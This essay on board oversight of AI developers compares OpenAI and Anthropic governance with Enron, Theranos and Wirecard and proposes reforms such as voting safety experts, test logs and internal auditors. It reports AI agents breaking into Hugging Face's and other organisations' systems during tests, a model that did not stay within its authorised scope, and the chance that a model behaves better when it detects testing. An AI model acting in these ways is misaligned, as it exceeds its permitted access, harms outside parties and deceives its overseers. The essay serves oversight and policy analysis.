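In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He helped develop the standard method of training language models on human feedback, and later founded a non-profit that studies whether AI systems are dangerous. He is probably better qualified to judge a safety claim than anyone on the boards of Enron, Theranos or Wirecard was to judge those companies' main claims.

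Christiano is also openly critical of the AI industry, including OpenAI. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, but stressed that these were subjective guesses. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and not by his presence, a request that would have helped Theranos's investors if its directors had made it.

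Kolter and Christiano are only observers on the board of OpenAI Group, which runs the business, so they have no vote there on Altman's pay or dismissal, or on how much the company spends on safety. OpenAI says it shares most directors between the Foundation's board and the company's to avoid "fragmented governance". One argument for keeping safety experts off the company's board is that a Foundation director can think about the mission without weighing it against profits.

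But the Foundation is supposed to control the company, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board. If that board makes a mistake, most of the Foundation's directors would be judging their own decision. Wirecard and its bank also shared supervisory board members.

The committee's main power is its final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, reported by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. This is a strong power, and no committee at Enron or Theranos had anything like it. But it is more limited than it seems, because a model can do harm before it is released.

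### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 technical report. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part.

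There seems to be no public record of when OpenAI's directors learned of the attack, what they asked or what they decided. Kolter had made no public comment on the safety incidents by mid-September, according to Сизов, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about Kolter's views.

The directors' role in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is just as unclear. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Safety and Security Committee may have refused the release, which would be evidence that it can overrule executives. But management may have withdrawn the model before the committee had to decide, which would show only that the executives were being careful.

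The public can see no more of what Anthropic's directors do. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The board's role in the response does not appear to be public either.

Boards have good reasons to keep their discussions private, because directors speak more freely and attackers learn less. But a committee could publish the date it considered a model and whether it approved, delayed or refused the release, without revealing any secrets. After a few years, outsiders could see whether the committee ever disagreed with management. Enron's investors had no such record, so they could not tell how rarely its directors dissented.

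### What directors can learn without management

On 16 July, an OpenAI director who read the news knew about as much about the attack as the company's executives did. Normally executives know far more than directors, and the questions are how much directors can still find out and how soon.

Directors can read what outsiders publish, such as METR's investigation, but that appeared six weeks after the attack. They can talk to employees, though OpenAI's directors in 2023 heard mainly from two executives and did not check what they said. They can also use their legal right to inspect company records, which covers test results as well as accounts. The Anthropic trustees' rights are less clear, because the agreement that governs the Trust is not public. *The Filing*, a post on a website for programmers, claims that the company briefs the trustees regularly on safety and that they can request outside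 reviews of its risk reports. A blog post is weak evidence, and a briefing written by the company would still give management's account.

Christiano also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. He can't use that job as another source of information, because he has to stay out of everything there that concerns OpenAI, and out of all model evaluations. This avoids a conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the government's best evaluators from evaluating models.

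### Evaluators, auditors and the White House accord

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as confirming the plan for evaluators, but says Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

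Evaluators inside a company can learn things that outsiders cannot. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only question a model and read its answers will miss problems. With access to its internal workings, training data and documentation, they can search much more thoroughly. Staff can also tell an on-site evaluator which tests the company ran and then dropped.

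How useful evaluators are to a board depends mainly on whom they report to. EY's forensic team at Wirecard worked for the executives, who blocked its investigation, while KPMG reported to the supervisory board and helped expose the fraud. If Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators report only to executives, their boards will gain little from the evaluations.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety, so the committee requirement changes little for them. Enron's board had five committees that met regularly and kept minutes, and it still failed to check management.

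The auditor could matter more, but the accord leaves companies free to change their minds. Illinois's audit law creates a duty that companies cannot drop when it becomes inconvenient. However, requiring an audit does not guarantee a good one. German law required EY to audit Wirecard every year, and EY still missed the fraud for years.

### Two experts who can vote

The lack of outside experts with votes is the easiest gap to fix. Each company could appoint at least two directors who have done technical work on AI safety and give them full votes on the board that runs the business. If there were only one, the other directors would tend to accept whatever that person said. Two can disagree in front of their colleagues, who then learn that the question is unsettled.

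The evidence that expertise helps boards comes mainly from accounting. Agrawal and Chadha found that companies with an independent financial expert on the board corrected their accounts far less often, and Theranos suggests what can happen when no director is ready to test the product. But Robert Jaedicke, an accounting professor, approved Enron's accounts, so expertise helps only if a director uses it to ask management difficult questions.

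OpenAI's board mishandled Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, when two of its three independent directors had worked on AI policy. Critics of giving AI experts a vote can cite this case, and would prefer directors who have run large organisations. It is a reason to have both kinds of director, with the experts still voting.

Finding experts without ties is much harder. Christiano used to work for OpenAI, and most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, have taken its research grants or have close friends there. A rule as strict as the stock exchanges' would exclude many of the best candidates. A company could accept people who used to work for a developer, but not people who own stock in a competitor or do paid work for the company itself. It could also promise not to hire its directors or trustees for two years after they leave. Some good candidates would refuse those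 terms. The benefit would probably be modest, because Enron's directors without ties voted the same way as those with ties.

### Access to staff and test results

If executives choose which test results the board sees, the board can learn little from good results, as the example of the ten tests showed. A company could solve much of this problem by logging each safety test before it starts, along with the test's purpose and what result would count as a failure. The safety committee could read the log and ask for the result of any test in it, so staff could no longer drop an unwelcome test without leaving a record.

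Theranos's directors could have used such a log to find every run of the syphilis test. Keeping one takes little extra work, since companies already keep computer records of most tests. But a log doesn't help with tests that nobody thinks of running, and staff might run informal trials first and log only the tests they expect to pass.

No director could read all the results, though. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. A director who spent 20 days a year on the company and read one every minute for eight hours a day would get through:

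**20 × 8 × 60 = 9,600**

Directors therefore need staff who work for them. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues for internal auditors, who are employees but report to the board and not to the executives whose work they examine. They could find weaknesses in a company's risk management, give directors a more accurate picture of it, and take concerns from employees, he argues. If Enron had had such auditors, someone like Sherron Watkins could have gone to them instead of writing to Kenneth Lay.

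Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down, that executives can capture it, and that it is only as good as the people who do it. Enron illustrates the risk of capture, since it paid Andersen for both its internal and outside audits. An AI company would also have to hire auditors who understand its research, and they could earn more by doing the research.

Managers can also object that staff may be less candid if directors speak to them directly. In Adams and Ferreira's model, executives tell a stricter board less, and researchers might put less in writing if they expect an auditor to read it. This is a serious drawback where safety depends on people admitting mistakes early. Aviation authorities deal with a similar problem by promising not to punish pilots who report their own errors, and a board could make the same promise.

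### A separate budget for outside checks

A safety committee may wait a long time for money to investigate the company if it has to ask the finance chief. The board could instead give the committee a fixed annual budget to hire outside evaluators, lawyers or engineers of its own choice. A budget of $20 million would be about 0.1 percent of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic took in from July to September 2026, a figure Mowshowitz cites.

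In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 people from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98 percent agreed that developers should let third parties audit their models. But on average the respondents agreed with all 50 of the survey's proposals, so the results are little help in deciding which ones to spend the most money on.

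A budget would not make evaluators independent, because the few organisations that can test frontier models well need the companies' permission to do so. An evaluator that embarrasses a company may not get early access to its next model, just as Andersen risked losing Enron's audit fee. The committee can reduce this pressure by promising evaluators several years of access and letting them publish their conclusions after removing dangerous details. Executives will reasonably object that outsiders might leak valuable secrets or instructions for misuse, but banks and weapons makers already let outsiders inspect sensitive work under strict rules.

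### Meetings without executives

The easiest of these proposals to adopt is for outside directors to meet alone at every board meeting, before the executives join them. Nasdaq requires independent directors to hold such sessions regularly, even at companies like Anthropic that are exempt from some of its other rules. In these sessions, directors might discover that they share a worry, as Westphal and Bednar's study suggests and as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

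Directors gain little from a private meeting if they have only management's slides to discuss. They should use part of it to hear from evaluators and internal auditors. Hearing from the auditor privately worked for Tina Kleingarn with EY but not for Jaedicke's committee with Andersen, so directors should ask specific questions, such as which result worried the evaluator most.

Executives may suspect a conspiracy whenever directors meet without them, and Altman has more reason to than most, since OpenAI's directors met without him in 2023 and dismissed him by surprise. If directors hold a session without executives at every board meeting, the session is not a sign of distrust. These sessions also should not end in a surprise dismissal.

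### Where the comparison fails

At Enron, Theranos and Wirecard, somebody inside the company knew the truth. Holmes knew which machines ran the blood tests, and whoever forged Wirecard's bank confirmations knew that they were forged. A director could in principle have got the facts from that person or from a document. At an AI company, it is possible that nobody knows the facts. For the first week, OpenAI's executives apparently did not know that their own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack, so they were not hiding it from the board.

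Directors who are good at catching liars may therefore still miss the danger, because the people who brief them may be honest and competent but wrong. As a simplified example, suppose a model does something dangerous in a small share of its tasks, and the company tests it on a random sample of tasks.

| How often the model does it | Chance that 1,000 tests all miss it | Chance that 10,000 tests all miss it |
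|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| Once in 10,000 tasks | 90% | 37% |
| Once in 100,000 tasks | 99% | 90% |

If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 clean tests are weak evidence that it is safe. If customers give it ten million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about 100 times a day. This can happen even if nobody has lied to the board and every figure in the board's papers is correct. The problem is probably worse in practice, because test tasks differ from real ones, and a model that can detect when it is being tested might behave better during tests.

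AI auditors also have no agreed standard to audit against. EY could have asked a bank whether the €1.9 billion was there. An AI auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety policy, but not whether the policy is good enough, because experts disagree widely about that. Christiano's 4 percent could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, and a year without a catastrophe would not tell us whether it was right. This makes it hard to hold directors responsible afterwards. It also makes it harder for them to challenge a confident chief executive, because they cannot point to a rule that he has broken.

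The victims would also be different. Investors in Enron, Theranos and Wirecard lost money, though Theranos's patients also received unreliable test results. Many of the remedies therefore give shareholders more power, and CII's criticism of SpaceX takes the same approach. But shareholders may profit from a risk that falls mostly on other people. Equal votes for all of SpaceX's investors would make it easier to remove a bad chief executive, but would not necessarily make xAI more cautious. Partly for this reason, OpenAI gave power to a charity and Anthropic to a trust, a protection that Enron didn't have. A reform that simply copied the rules for listed companies could weaken that protection.

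Boards may also be too slow. Enron's directors normally met five times a year, and the Hugging Face attack was over in three days. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. A board that met as often as Enron's would meet seven or eight times before then. Directors can deal with this only by deciding in advance which events should stop a test or a training run, and giving someone at the company the authority to stop it without waiting for the board.
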